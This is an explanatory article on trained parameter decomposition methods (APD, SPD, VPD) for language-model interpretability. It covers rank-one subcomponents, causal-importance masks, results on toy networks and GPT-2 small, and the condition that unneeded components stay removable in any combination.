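# Trained parameter decomposition and the ablation robustness of learned components in language models

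## Weights as sums of simple parts

A neural network's weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how it turns an input into an output. Parameter decomposition is a family of methods that rewrite these weights as a sum of many simple pieces, in the hope that researchers can study the pieces one at a time. It belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to recover the algorithms a trained network has learned.

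Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, set out the approach in *Interpretability in Parameter Space* and tried it on toy networks. In *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) introduced SPD, a more stable version that needs less computation. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) used a further version, VPD, to decompose a small but complete language model.

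### Read and write directions

Most of a network's weights sit in matrices. A weight matrix $W$ takes a list of numbers $x$, a vector, and returns another vector, $Wx$. The simplest matrix that does anything at all is the outer product of two vectors, $UV^\top$. Applied to an input, it gives

$$UV^\top x = U\,(V^\top x).$$

The bracket is a single number, which is large when $x$ points along $V$ and zero when $x$ is perpendicular to $V$. The matrix returns $U$ multiplied by that number, so the output lies along $U$ for every input. Such a matrix has rank one. $V$ is the read vector and $U$ is the write vector. A rank-one piece of a weight matrix is a subcomponent, and a group of subcomponents that act together as one mechanism, possibly across several matrices, is a component.

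Every matrix is a sum of rank-one pieces, and any matrix of rank two or more is such a sum in infinitely many ways. Take

$$W=\begin{pmatrix}3&1\\1&3\end{pmatrix}.$$

One split goes by columns:

$$W=\begin{pmatrix}3&0\\1&0\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\0&3\end{pmatrix}.$$

The first part reads the first coordinate and writes $(3,1)$; the second reads the second coordinate and writes $(1,3)$. Another split is

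$$W=\begin{pmatrix}2&2\\2&2\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\-1&1\end{pmatrix},$$

where one part reads the sum of the coordinates and the other reads their difference. (This is the singular value decomposition, which picks out orthogonal parts and orders them by size.) Nothing limits the count to two, either:

$$W=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&2\end{pmatrix}.$$

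All three splits are exact, so the matrix alone gives no reason to prefer one, but the inputs do. On the input $(1,1)$ the output is $(4,4)$. The column split uses both of its parts to produce this, $(3,1)+(1,3)$, while the first part of the sum-and-difference split produces it alone and the second contributes nothing. On the input $(1,0)$, one column part is enough, but the sum-and-difference split uses both of its parts. The sum-and-difference split therefore suits a network whose inputs mostly lie along the diagonals, and the column split suits one whose inputs arrive one coordinate at a time. Later layers matter too. If no later layer is affected by the direction $(1,-1)$, the part that reads the difference can be removed without changing the network's output on any input, however large that part's entries are.

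### The matrices of a transformer

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and returns a probability for every possible next token. In a transformer, the standard architecture, each token position carries a vector called the residual stream. Each layer has two blocks and adds to this vector.

The attention block moves information between positions. Its query matrix $W_Q$ and key matrix $W_K$ turn the vector at each position into a query and a key. The dot product of one position's query with another position's key gives an attention score, and the softmax function converts the scores into proportions that sum to one. The block uses these proportions to weight the information that the value matrix $W_V$ extracts from each position, and the output matrix $W_O$ writes the result back into the residual stream. The block does this in parallel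 in several slices called heads, each with its own attention pattern.

The MLP (multilayer perceptron) block processes each position separately. An up matrix maps the position's vector to a longer one, a nonlinear function acts on each entry individually, and a down matrix maps the result back to the original length. The entries of the longer vector are called neurons.

The language model that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed with VPD has 67 million parameters, which is small by current standards. It has a residual stream of 768 numbers and four layers, each with six attention heads of 128 dimensions and 3,072 neurons. Each layer has six matrices, for a total of 24, not counting the matrices that convert tokens to vectors and back. A subcomponent of a query matrix reads one direction of the residual stream and writes one direction of the query. If a subcomponent of the key matrix writes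 a similar direction in response to an earlier token, the two together raise the attention score between those positions.

Researchers test whether a part matters on a given input by ablating it, which means reducing its contribution partly or entirely, and then running the network again. For subcomponents, they replace $W$ with $\sum_c m_c U_c V_c^\top$, where each $m_c$ lies between 0 and 1.

Two quantities measure the damage. Cross-entropy loss scores a model against real text. It is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over many tokens. A model that gave equal probability to all 50,277 tokens in the vocabulary of the VPD network would score 10.8. The trained network scores 2.71, which is about as good as an even guess among 15 tokens. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence needs no right answer, because it compares two sets of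 predictions with each other:

$$D(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_i P_i \log\frac{P_i}{Q_i}.$$

The KL divergence is zero only when $P$ and $Q$ are identical. If the original network gives two candidate tokens 80% and 20%, and the ablated network gives them 50% each, the divergence is about 0.19. KL is a harder test to pass than cross-entropy, because an ablated network that does better than the original on some tokens and worse on others can keep the same cross-entropy, while its KL divergence rises on both kinds of token.

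### Why neurons and heads are poor units

The parts already present in a network's architecture, such as neurons, have drawbacks as units of explanation. A neuron-by-neuron account of a network would be perfectly accurate, as Braun and colleagues observe. But it would be needlessly long, and each neuron in it would represent several things at once. Researchers call a neuron polysemantic when it responds to several unrelated properties of the input. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) remark that single-purpose neurons seem to be rare in large language models.

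Attention heads have the same problem. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) listed the ten learned features most strongly attributed to each head of GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model. Only 14 heads had ten closely related features, which suggests that about 90% of the heads perform at least two different tasks. This is an estimate, since a feature can be spurious and an analyst can miss a pattern, but a separate experiment without learned features confirmed the finding for one head. Conversely, about a quarter of the attention units learned in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) were spread over several heads.

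Neurons now look like a better starting point for decomposition than most of the field had assumed, though still not like the final parts. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) kept only the most active neurons at each token and trained a small linear correction on top. The resulting model stayed closer to the original's predictions, by KL divergence, than one built from transcoders, which are learned sparse replacements for MLP layers. At their highest activations, the neurons were also about as easy to interpret as transcoder features. But over a broader range of activations they were still polysemantic, and they did badly on fine-grained concepts. In tests on common two-word phrases, the selected transcoder feature fired on the phrase 75.6% of the time, while the selected neuron almost never did.

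### Superposition, and why the parts can outnumber the dimensions

The usual explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, in which the network represents more features than the layer has dimensions. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents as a direction in its activations. An $n$-dimensional space can contain only $n$ mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of *almost* perpendicular directions grows exponentially with $n$. Because these directions overlap slightly, activating one feature looks like weakly activating its neighbours, which is called interference. If features are sparse (each is rarely active), interference seldom does harm, and a nonlinear function can filter out much of it.

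Elhage and colleagues showed this in a network trained to compress five features into two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were active most of the time, the network stored only the two most important. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, as the corners of a pentagon. Neighbouring corners are 72 degrees apart, so activating one feature at strength 1 produces a false signal of about 0.31 on each neighbour and about −0.81 on each of the other two. Adding a small negative offset and then applying a ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero, removes all four false signals.

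Polysemantic neurons do not prove superposition, however. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) explains that a layer may have no more features than dimensions but represent them along directions rotated relative to the neurons, so that every neuron responds to a mixture of features.

The pentagon also shows why a good decomposition may need more parts than the rank of the matrix. The matrix maps five inputs to two dimensions, so two rank-one parts are enough to rebuild it, but a typical input, with one feature active, would then need both. Five parts, each mapping one input to one corner of the pentagon, add up to the same matrix, and a typical input needs only one of them. Braun and colleagues recovered this five-part solution by running their method on the network. In a language model, features may outnumber dimensions on both sides of a matrix, so the number of useful parts can exceed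 both its rows and its columns.

Networks can also compute in superposition, at least in principle. Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, gave a theoretical construction of a one-layer network that evaluates the logical AND of every pair among $m$ features, roughly $m^2/2$ functions, with a number of neurons that grows only as $m^{2/3}$, up to logarithmic factors. *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (2026) describes a 50-neuron network trained to apply a ReLU to each of 100 sparse inputs, which appears to compute all 100 functions in superposition. The network assigns each input its own small set of neurons, and the sets overlap. The neuron therefore fails as a unit in both ways, since one function uses several neurons and one neuron serves several functions. The network is a toy, and it learned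 this solution under an unusual training loss, the fourth power of the error. It is less clear how far any of this carries over to real language models, as Elhage and colleagues said of their own results.

### Decomposing activations or weights

Most attempts to find better units have decomposed activations, the vectors that pass through a network as it runs. A sparse autoencoder maps an activation vector to a much longer list that is nearly all zeros, then rebuilds the vector as a weighted sum of learned directions, one for each non-zero entry. A transcoder uses the same kind of list to predict an MLP layer's output from its input. Dunefsky (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, trained transcoders on models of up to 1.4 billion parameters. Researchers have learned much about what networks represent from both tools, but those who turned to weights object that both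 fit new functions to the network's inputs and outputs. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that because these functions differ in form from the network's own, it is hard to trace their account back to the parameters that do the computing, or to use it to edit those parameters.

Another worry is that the network may not use the structure found in its activations. A post from Apollo Research, *activation space interpretability may be doomed*, gives the example of a layer that represents red squares, blue squares, red circles and blue circles, while later layers read colour and shape separately. A sparse autoencoder is trained to use few active entries, so it will learn four directions, one per object, because this takes one active entry per object instead of two. The mistake can't be detected from the activations alone, but it can be detected from the later weights, which have one read direction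 for colour and another for shape. Good scores are also weak evidence that an autoencoder has found structure the network uses. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), baselines with frozen, random parts matched fully trained autoencoders on reconstruction, interpretability, probing and causal editing.

Critics of the post replied that researchers can often tell whether the network uses a feature by intervening on it and watching the output, and one of the post's writers agreed that the argument was not conclusive. Weights also have a disadvantage, because a network has far more of them than it has activations at any one layer.

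### Four properties of a good decomposition

The approach assumes that removing a mechanism affects the output only on inputs that use it. In Braun and colleagues' example, a network stores the fact that the sky is blue in one mechanism, perhaps scattered over many neurons and several layers. Removing that mechanism should change the output only on prompts that call for the fact. Braun and colleagues required that the parts sum to the original weights, that each input need few of them, and that they be simple. In the VPD paper, Bushnaq and colleagues list removability separately as a fourth requirement. These requirements can conflict, so each method has to balance them.

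1. The parts sum to the network's weights. This is parameter faithfulness, and it asks for more than matching behaviour, because two networks with different weights can produce the same outputs.

2. Few parts are needed on any given input. Chopping a matrix into its individual entries would satisfy the first demand perfectly and explain nothing, since most inputs would need most of the entries.

3. The unneeded parts are removable in any combination, wholly or partly, with little change in the output. Every selection that includes the needed parts has to work, which is stricter than asking that the network survive the removal of all the others at once. SPD and VPD train a score between 0 and 1, the causal importance, to predict how far each part can be ablated on each input.

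4. Each part is simple. Without this demand the whole network would count as a single part that sums to the weights and is needed everywhere. Restricting the parts to rank one goes most of the way, but two unrelated parts that share a write vector can merge into one without raising the rank, since $UV_1^\top + UV_2^\top = U(V_1+V_2)^\top$. Bushnaq and colleagues saw signs of such mergers in some of their decompositions, where one subcomponent seemed to serve two unrelated computations, depending on whether the input pointed along its read vector or against it.

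## Learning components with randomly sampled masks

In January 2025, Braun and colleagues introduced Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition (APD), the first method to optimize for these four properties by gradient descent. APD needed too much memory and tuning to work beyond toy networks. SPD, which followed five months later, stores the parts in less memory and uses random ablations to identify which ones the network needs for a given input.

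### Selecting parts by attribution

APD represents all of a network's weights as one list of $N$ numbers. Each component is another list of the same length, so it can have entries in every matrix and be of any rank. Training adjusts the components so that their sum matches the network's weights and a few of them reproduce the network's output on each input. A penalty on the singular values of each component's matrices pushes the component towards low rank and few layers.

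Braun and colleagues used gradient attributions to choose the components for each input. A gradient is the rate at which an output changes as each weight changes. Combining it with a component's entries gives an estimate of how much the output would change without that component, which takes less computation than actually removing the component. APD adds up only the components with the highest estimates, runs the network a second time with those weights alone, and trains the new output to match the original. The researcher has to set $k$, the average number of components kept per input, in advance.

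On the five-feature network that stores its features as a pentagon, APD's components pointed in almost exactly the right directions (a mean cosine similarity of 0.998) but had only 89% of the correct length. On a larger version with 40 features in ten dimensions, they had about 94% of the correct length. Braun and colleagues suspected that the components were too short because the rank penalty conflicted with the reconstruction loss. In a toy network that computes 100 functions with 50 neurons, APD found a component for each function, though some components also partly computed a second function.

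Memory is the most obvious obstacle to using APD on larger networks. Each component is as big as the network, so Braun and colleagues put worst-case memory use on the order of $N^2$. The language model matrices later decomposed with VPD hold about 28 million weights, so ten thousand APD components for them would require storing 280 billion numbers.

Tuning was nearly as serious a problem. APD requires $k$, the number of components used for each input, to be set at the start, although a decomposition should reveal this number. The results were very sensitive to $k$, and setting it too high spreads one function over several components. Gradient attributions can also be misleading, because they estimate the effect of removing a component by extrapolating linearly from a tiny change. When a softmax is saturated, for example, the gradient is close to zero even if removing the component would change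 the attention pattern. These attribution errors were hard to correct because only the top $k$ components received any training signal from the second run.

### Rank-one parts and a learned importance score

SPD splits each weight matrix into $C$ rank-one subcomponents, where $C$ can be larger than the matrix's rank. A subcomponent of a 768 by 3,072 matrix takes 3,840 numbers to store, while the matrix itself takes 2.4 million. At 3,840 numbers each, the 38,912 subcomponents that VPD later used for its language model total fewer than 150 million numbers.

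Since each part has rank one and sits in a single matrix from the outset, SPD can drop the penalty on singular values, which largely removes the shrinkage the penalty caused. The disadvantage is that SPD splits a mechanism that has higher rank or spans several matrices into several parts, which then have to be grouped into components. The right grouping is obvious in toy networks, but in general finding it requires a clustering algorithm, which Bushnaq and colleagues left for later work.

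SPD also replaces the attribution with a learned prediction. Each subcomponent has its own very small network, $\gamma_c$, which takes one number as input and returns the causal importance $g_c$:

$$h_c = V_c^\top a, \qquad g_c = \sigma_H\big(\gamma_c(h_c)\big).$$

Here $a$ is the vector that reaches the matrix in the original network, so $h_c$ measures how strongly the input points along the subcomponent's read vector. In most of the toy experiments, $\gamma_c$ had one hidden layer of 16 neurons. The hard sigmoid $\sigma_H$ clips the output of $\gamma_c$ to the range from 0 to 1, so unlike a smooth sigmoid, it can return exactly 0 or 1. Its gradient is zero for inputs outside that range, so training uses versions with a slight slope there.

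A causal importance of 0 predicts that the subcomponent can go entirely, and 0.95 predicts that up to 5% of it can. These values have no labels to learn from. Training has to find them by trying ablations, which SPD does with a stochastic mask for each subcomponent:

$$m_c = g_c + (1-g_c)\,r_c, \qquad r_c \sim \mathcal{U}(0,1).$$

The random number $r_c$ is uniform between 0 and 1, so the mask is uniform between $g_c$ and 1. A subcomponent with importance 1 always has a mask of 1, while one with importance 0 can have any mask from 0 to 1. SPD multiplies each subcomponent by its mask and runs the network with the resulting matrix, $W'$.

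The training loss has four terms:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SPD}}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{faith}}+\beta_1\mathcal{L}_{\text{stoch}}+\beta_2\mathcal{L}_{\text{layer}}+\beta_3\mathcal{L}_{\text{imp}}.$$

The faithfulness loss is the squared difference between each weight and the sum of the subcomponents at that position, averaged over all $N$ weights:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{faith}}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{l}\Big\|W^l-\sum_c U^l_c (V^l_c)^\top\Big\|^2.$$

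The stochastic reconstruction loss compares the output of the network with all its matrices masked to the output of the original:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{stoch}}=D\big(f(x\,|\,W'^1,\dots,W'^L),\;f(x\,|\,W^1,\dots,W^L)\big).$$

$D$ is KL divergence for a language model and can be mean squared error for a network that outputs plain numbers. Masking all the matrices at once makes this loss noisy, so a layerwise version masks one matrix at a time, leaves the others intact and averages the results. This version still computes $D$ at the network's final output. If the subcomponents sum exactly to the weights, each layerwise run is a special case of the full one in which every $r$ outside the chosen matrix equals 1.

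With these terms alone, training could set every importance to 1 and never ablate anything. The importance minimality loss prevents this by charging for importance:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{imp}}=\sum_{l}\sum_c |g_c^l|^p .$$

The exponent $p$ determines whether the loss pushes harder on large or small importances. At $p=2$, lowering an importance from 1 to 0.9 reduces the loss by 0.19, while lowering it from 0.1 to 0 reduces it by only 0.01, so small values tend to stay above zero. At $p=0.5$, the same two changes reduce the loss by 0.05 and 0.32, which pushes small values strongly to zero. As $p$ approaches 0, the loss approaches a count of the subcomponents with non-zero importance.

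Sparse autoencoders cannot use an exponent above 1 in the same way, because training would favor splitting entries. At $p=2$, one active entry of size 1 has a penalty of 1, while two entries of size one half have a total penalty of only 0.5. In SPD, splitting a needed subcomponent produces two needed parts, each with an importance near 1, so the penalty doubles. Bushnaq and colleagues could therefore use $p=1$ or $p=2$ in their toy experiments.

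### One training step

Take the matrix from the first section as an entire network, so that its output is $Wx$, and suppose that inputs arrive one coordinate at a time:

$$W=\begin{pmatrix}3&1\\1&3\end{pmatrix}.$$

Partway through training, let the three subcomponents be as follows.

| Subcomponent | Write vector $U$ | Read vector $V$ | Importance $g$ on $(1,0)$ | Random $r$ | Mask $m$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
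| A | $(2.8,\,1)$ | $(1,0)$ | 1 | 0.6 | 1 |
| B | $(1,\,3)$ | $(0,1)$ | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| C | $(0.4,\,0)$ | $(1,0)$ | 0.2 | 0.75 | 0.8 |

A and B are almost the column split, and C repeats a small part of A. The three components sum to 3.2 in the top left corner, where $W$ has 3, so the faithfulness loss is $0.2^2/4=0.01$.

On the input $(1,0)$ the correct output is $(3,1)$. The mask for C is $0.2+0.8\times0.75=0.8$. B reads a zero and contributes nothing, whatever its mask. The masked output is

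$$1\times(2.8,\,1)+0.8\times(0.4,\,0)=(3.12,\,1),$$

and the mean squared error is $0.12^2/2=0.0072$. With only one matrix, the layerwise loss has the same value. At $p=1$ the importances sum to 1.2, and with a coefficient of 0.003, which Bushnaq and colleagues used for the five-feature network, they cost 0.0036. If both reconstruction terms have coefficient 1, the total is $0.01+0.0072+0.0072+0.0036=0.028$.

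Gradient descent then adjusts the read vectors, the write vectors and the small importance networks together. After this draw, it shrinks C's write vector, lowers C's importance, and shrinks A's first entry even though that entry is already too small.

A later draw corrects that. If C's random number had been 0, its mask would have been 0.2 and the output $(2.88,1)$, which is wrong by the same amount in the other direction. No change to A alone can remove both errors, because the output changes with C's mask. Raising C's importance to 1 would remove both, but the importance loss penalizes that. The loss is lower if C shrinks to zero and A's first entry grows to 3, because C's importance can then fall to zero without adding any error. This leaves the column split, which suits these inputs.

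### Why random draws, and what makes the sum exact

Ideally, every permitted mask would leave the output unchanged (the next section explains why). But each mask can take any value in a range, so there are infinitely many combinations to test. Even if each subcomponent could only be on or off, 19 unneeded subcomponents would allow 524,288 combinations, each requiring a forward pass through the network.

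SPD instead draws one random combination per input at each step, and Bushnaq and colleagues found a single draw sufficient. A combination that does damage adds to the loss whenever it is drawn, so over many steps training reduces the average damage across combinations. For the small superposition networks, training ran for 40,000 steps with 4,096 inputs each, or about 160 million random masks. The randomness also helps components that would otherwise receive no training signal. A subcomponent with a predicted importance of 0 is still partly on in almost every draw, so gradients reach it and can correct the prediction if it is wrong.

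Random masks are a much weaker test of the worst case when there are many unneeded parts. Suppose 500 of them each raise an output by 0.01 and another 500 each lower it by 0.01. Under random masks, these effects mostly cancel, typically leaving an error of about 0.09. Keeping all the parts that raise the output and removing all those that lower it gives an error of 5, but random sampling will practically never pick that combination. VPD therefore adds adversarial masks, which it finds by searching for those that do the most damage.

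VPD also closes the gap between the subcomponents and the weights. In SPD the sum is only approximately right, as with the 3.2 in the example. In the VPD paper, Bushnaq and colleagues define a remainder for each matrix, which they call the Delta-component:

$$\Delta^l = W^l-\sum_c U_c^l (V_c^l)^\top .$$

In the example, the remainder has −0.2 in the top left corner and zeros elsewhere. Adding it makes the sum exact throughout training, but the sum would be exact even if all the subcomponents were zero, because the remainder would then be $W$. The method therefore always gives the remainder a causal importance of 0. Its mask can then take any value between 0 and 1, so training penalises a decomposition in which the output depends on the remainder. The old faithfulness loss stays on as an auxiliary term that keeps the remainder small.

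### Toy networks with known answers

Bushnaq and colleagues tested SPD on networks simple enough that they could mostly work out the right parts beforehand. In the superposition networks, the expected parts are the columns of the matrix that compresses the features, one for each feature. The other networks apply $y=x+\text{ReLU}(x)$ to each of 100 or 102 inputs, with about half as many neurons as inputs. "Length" in the table is the average length of the recovered columns relative to the true ones.

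| Toy network | Expected parts | SPD's result |
|---|---|---|
| 5 features in 2 dimensions | 5 columns | All 5, length 0.993 |
| 40 features in 10 dimensions | 40 columns | All 40, length 1.010 |
| 5 features in 2 dimensions, with an added identity matrix | 5 columns, plus 2 parts for the identity | As expected, length 0.992 |
| 40 features in 10 dimensions, with an added identity matrix | 40 columns, plus 10 parts for the identity | As expected, length 1.031 |
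| 100 functions, 50 neurons in one layer | 100 input parts; output matrix uncertain | 100 input parts; 50 output parts that act together |
| 100 functions, 25 neurons in each of two layers | 100 input components across both layers; one output component | As expected |
| 102 functions, 17 neurons in each of three layers | 102 input components across all layers; one output component | As expected |

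In the four superposition networks, the directions of the recovered columns matched the true ones to three decimal places. For the five-feature network, the researchers supplied 20 subcomponents, and the 15 surplus ones shrank to almost nothing. This matters for larger networks, where no one knows the right number of subcomponents in advance. APD failed on the networks with an identity matrix and struggled with more than two layers.

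The identity matrix tests for feature splitting, in which a sparse autoencoder or transcoder with more entries divides the same features into finer ones. The matrix copies the two-dimensional vector that stores the five features. A transcoder could give each feature its own copying direction, which would make the description look sparser even though the network contains only one copying operation.

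The requirement that the parts sum to the weights rules this out. The trace of a matrix is the sum of its diagonal entries. A rank-one matrix that copies some direction at full strength has trace 1, so the sum of five such matrices has trace 5. The two-by-two identity has trace 2, so five such matrices cannot sum to it. SPD instead returns two subcomponents that are needed on nearly every input.

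The output matrix of the 50-neuron network is weaker evidence, because the researchers did not know its correct decomposition. APD had split this matrix into 100 parts, roughly one per function. SPD split it into 50 parts that together form a single map. Bushnaq and colleagues think SPD's decomposition is correct and that APD's was wrong because $k$ was badly chosen. They point out that SPD's parts follow the network's computation more closely.

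But their result also depends on the strength of the importance penalty. When it was too strong, SPD also broke the output matrix into roughly one part per function, and importances that should have been 1 were far lower. When it was too weak, a single input activated many input parts. The choice was not arbitrary, because they could reject the strong setting for its high reconstruction losses, and SPD is much less sensitive to the penalty than APD is to $k$. Choosing the penalty still takes some judgement, particularly in a network whose correct decomposition is unknown. The results for the two- and three-layer networks also varied with the random seed, and in the two-layer network the parts' contributions through the neurons were slightly too large, for reasons the researchers did not understand.

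### From toy networks to GPT-2 small

None of these networks processes a sequence. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (Christensen and Smith, 2025) extended SPD to transformers, which first required changing the importance function. The original function receives one number from one position. In the phrase "the river bank, the bank manager", it might have to give both occurrences of "bank" the same score, although the later one matters more for predicting what follows "manager". Christensen and Smith added a small attention layer so that a subcomponent's score at one position could depend on the other tokens. With this layer, training on sequences of 1,024 tokens ran at 6 steps per second, compared with 9 or 10 for the simpler functions.

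The test model was a transformer with two attention layers, one head in each, no MLP blocks and a vocabulary of 128 tokens. A special token appears once at a random place in the sequence and again at the end, and the network has to copy the token that followed it the first time. It can do this in two steps. In the first layer, the token to be copied attends to the special token just before it, which marks its position as the one to copy from. In the second layer, the final special token attends to the marked position and retrieves the token's identity. Researchers call this circuit an induction head.

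SPD started with 100 subcomponents for each matrix and used one in each of the query and key matrices, one in the first value matrix and 11 in the second. It makes sense that the second value matrix needs more, since it has to carry the identity of one token out of 128. The active subcomponents appeared at the expected positions. In the first layer, the key subcomponent matches a token to the position after it. When Christensen and Smith removed the positional information from the query, attention to the special token fell from 1.0 to 0.09.

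The subcomponents reproduced the network's output almost perfectly, with a reconstruction loss of about 0.0001. They matched its attention patterns less evenly, with a KL divergence from the original of 0.002 in the second layer but 0.385 in the first. Only one position in the first layer matters for the task, so the mismatch may lie at positions that don't affect the task. Still, a low loss at the output doesn't guarantee that the subcomponents reproduce the network's internal behaviour.

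Christensen and Smith then applied SPD to GPT-2 small, using just two sentences: "Kobe Bryant plays the sport of basketball" and "Tiger Woods plays the sport of golf". Most of the model's weights are irrelevant to these sentences, so the subcomponents can use the spare capacity to build a new, shorter mechanism, such as a few parts in the last layer that write the answer directly. The original losses did not prevent this, so Christensen and Smith added versions that replace a random subset of the decomposed layers and leave the rest of the model intact. A new mechanism then can't depend on its own layer being present, and it may conflict with the original weights in other layers. Bushnaq and colleagues later described the experiment as a decomposition of a single layer, but these losses only make sense when several layers are decomposed.

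The result had 96 active subcomponents. In the first MLP layer, two were active only on the tokens of "Kobe Bryant" and one only on "Woods". Christensen and Smith tested these by editing the original model, removing the part of the weight matrix along each subcomponent's read and write directions. This sharply reduced the probability of the right sport for that athlete and had little effect on the sentence about the other athlete or on a set of 100 unrelated facts. For Bryant, the full effect required editing the directions for both his first name and his surname. After the edit for Woods, the model could still name him when asked for golf's most famous athlete, so the edit removed only the link from his name to the sport.

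This is good evidence that the directions matter for those two predictions, but we can infer little from it about whether SPD can decompose GPT-2 small as a whole. Christensen and Smith describe the 96 subcomponents as a 99% reduction in size, but two sentences use very little of what a language model can do. They also warn that an attention head with no active query or key subcomponents still spreads its attention evenly, so the count leaves out some computation that still runs. No one had yet measured how well an SPD decomposition held up under ablations chosen to do damage.

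### The objection to the faithfulness loss

A reader made a more basic criticism in a comment on Bushnaq and colleagues' post about SPD on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers discuss their work. The reader argued that the faithfulness loss leaves the method with almost nothing to find, because a single weight matrix is a linear map. If the features that reach it are linearly independent, SPD can separate them, which amounts to finding a basis. If there are too many features to be linearly independent, SPD returns the whole map. The 50-neuron network seemed to support this. SPD separated its 100 inputs, which sit in a 1,000-dimensional space, but did not split the output matrix, which has to carry the results of 100 functions from only 50 neurons. The reader added that in superposition the same weights serve several computations, so the true parts ought to sum to more than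 the weights.

The objection is right about what SPD does for a purely linear step. In the trace calculation, for example, five full-strength copiers sum to more than the identity, so SPD rejects them. One of the researchers replied that this is the desired result when the network really applies one map to everything. On their account, superposition can give a network more variables than dimensions but not more circuits than weights, and the circuits' weights add up to the network's in their theoretical constructions.

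The reply also noted that the nonlinear functions between matrices affect which subcomponents can be removed. In the pentagon network, the ReLU removes the false signals that an active feature sends to the other outputs, so the subcomponents that write those signals can be wholly or partly removed without affecting the final output. They would all be needed to preserve the matrix's own output. Because SPD measures damage after the nonlinearity, it can separate parts that a linear analysis would keep together.

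The reader also believed that SPD could not split a matrix into more useful parts than its larger dimension. The researcher saw no reason for such a limit and had found far more live subcomponents than that in one matrix of a tiny language model, but called the result very preliminary and conceded that none of the published toy networks demonstrated it directly. The totals in the later VPD paper do not settle the question. The first layer of Bushnaq and colleagues' language model has 3,709 alive subcomponents, defined as those with a mean causal importance above $10^{-6}$. The larger dimensions of the layer's six matrices add up to 9,216, so the layer as a whole is well below the supposed limit, though an individual matrix could still exceed it.

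The reader and the researcher disagreed about output matrices. The reader pointed out that an MLP's output matrix in a transformer can affect the model's predictions directly, without passing through another MLP, and expected SPD to reveal little about it. The researcher replied that when a network computes in superposition, writing each result back separately is very noisy, so the network will often do best to use the output matrix as one global map. The reader doubted that this holds for real models, which might arrange their features so that the interference helps. The researcher thought that this could not work in general, but accepted that the 50-neuron network was a poorer test of superposition than the team had hoped.

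They arrived at a concrete test case for the method. Suppose an MLP layer recognises more two-word phrases than the residual stream has dimensions, and writes a particular vector for each. The researcher first guessed that SPD should find one subcomponent of the input matrix for each phrase, active only on that phrase.

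## What ablation robustness requires of components

One subcomponent per phrase is a good answer only if switching the subcomponents for all the other phrases on or off, in any combination, leaves the prediction unchanged. SPD and VPD both train towards this property, called ablation robustness, and the case for their components depends heavily on it. A decomposition can do very well on weaker tests and have nothing to do with how the network works.

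### The formal condition

Call the parts of a decomposition $\theta_1, \theta_2, \dots$ and let $S(x)$ be the set of parts that are important on the input $x$. If each part can only be on or off, the condition is

$$f\Big(x\,\Big|\,\sum_{c\in T}\theta_c\Big)\approx f(x\,|\,\theta)\quad\text{for every set } T \text{ that contains } S(x),$$

where $f(x\,|\,\theta)$ is the output of the network when its weights are $\theta$.

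In the SPD paper, Bushnaq and colleagues stated the condition for partial removal as well. With $W'(r)$ for the weights under SPD's masks, $g_c+(1-g_c)r_c$, it becomes

$$f(x\,|\,W'(r))\approx f(x\,|\,W)\quad\text{for every } r.$$

Each $r_c$ can take any value from 0 to 1. When every $r_c$ is 0, the masks equal the causal importances, so all the unimportant parts are off together. When every $r_c$ is 1, all the parts are fully on, including the remainder, and the result is the original network. The possible masks form a box with one dimension for each part that isn't fully important. These two settings are opposite corners of the box, and a decomposition can be exact at both but wrong almost everywhere else.

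In a language model the box is very large, partly because the masks can differ from one token position to the next. A single run of the network may therefore use a different matrix at every position, and the condition applies to the output at every position. With 38,912 subcomponents, 24 remainders and 512 positions, a full-length sequence in the VPD network has about 20 million masks, nearly all of them free to vary.

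The condition is demanding only when training also pushes for few important parts, because the mask of a fully important part can't change. The condition also doesn't specify how close the outputs must be, which matters a good deal.

### What the weaker test lets through

A much simpler test is to remove all the unimportant components at once and check whether the output changes. This tests only one of the possible ablations, and Bushnaq and colleagues point out that a set of components can pass it if they happen to cancel each other out.

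Suppose a model gives each of two tokens a probability of 50%. Part A adds 2 to the first token's logit, and part B subtracts 2 from it. Removing both parts leaves the prediction unchanged. Removing only A lowers the first token's probability to 12%, and removing only B raises it to 88%. In either case, the KL divergence from the original prediction is 0.43.

Both parts would pass the simple test with an importance of 0. The full condition requires an importance of 1 for both, because if only A were protected, B could still be removed. Both parts are active on this input, and the output depends on the balance between them. Together they have no net effect, so a shorter description could omit both and still give the right output, but a researcher who relied on it and deleted only A would shift the prediction from 50% to 12%.

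Bushnaq and colleagues describe a worse possible failure, in which the decomposition amounts to a lookup table. For every data point $x$ in the training set, it contains a low-rank set of weights $\theta_x$ chosen to reproduce the original network's output on that one point, so that $f(x\,|\,\theta_x)=f(x\,|\,\theta)$. Each $\theta_x$ is marked as important on $x$ and unimportant everywhere else. One last part, equal to the original weights minus the sum of all the $\theta_x$, is marked as unimportant on every input.

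This decomposition scores very well on formal measures, even though anyone could construct the invented parts from the network's outputs alone. The parts sum exactly to the weights, and because the last part absorbs the difference, even VPD's penalty on the size of the remainder is zero. Each input needs only one part, which has low rank. But the parts reveal nothing about the network's algorithm and give no guidance on a new input.

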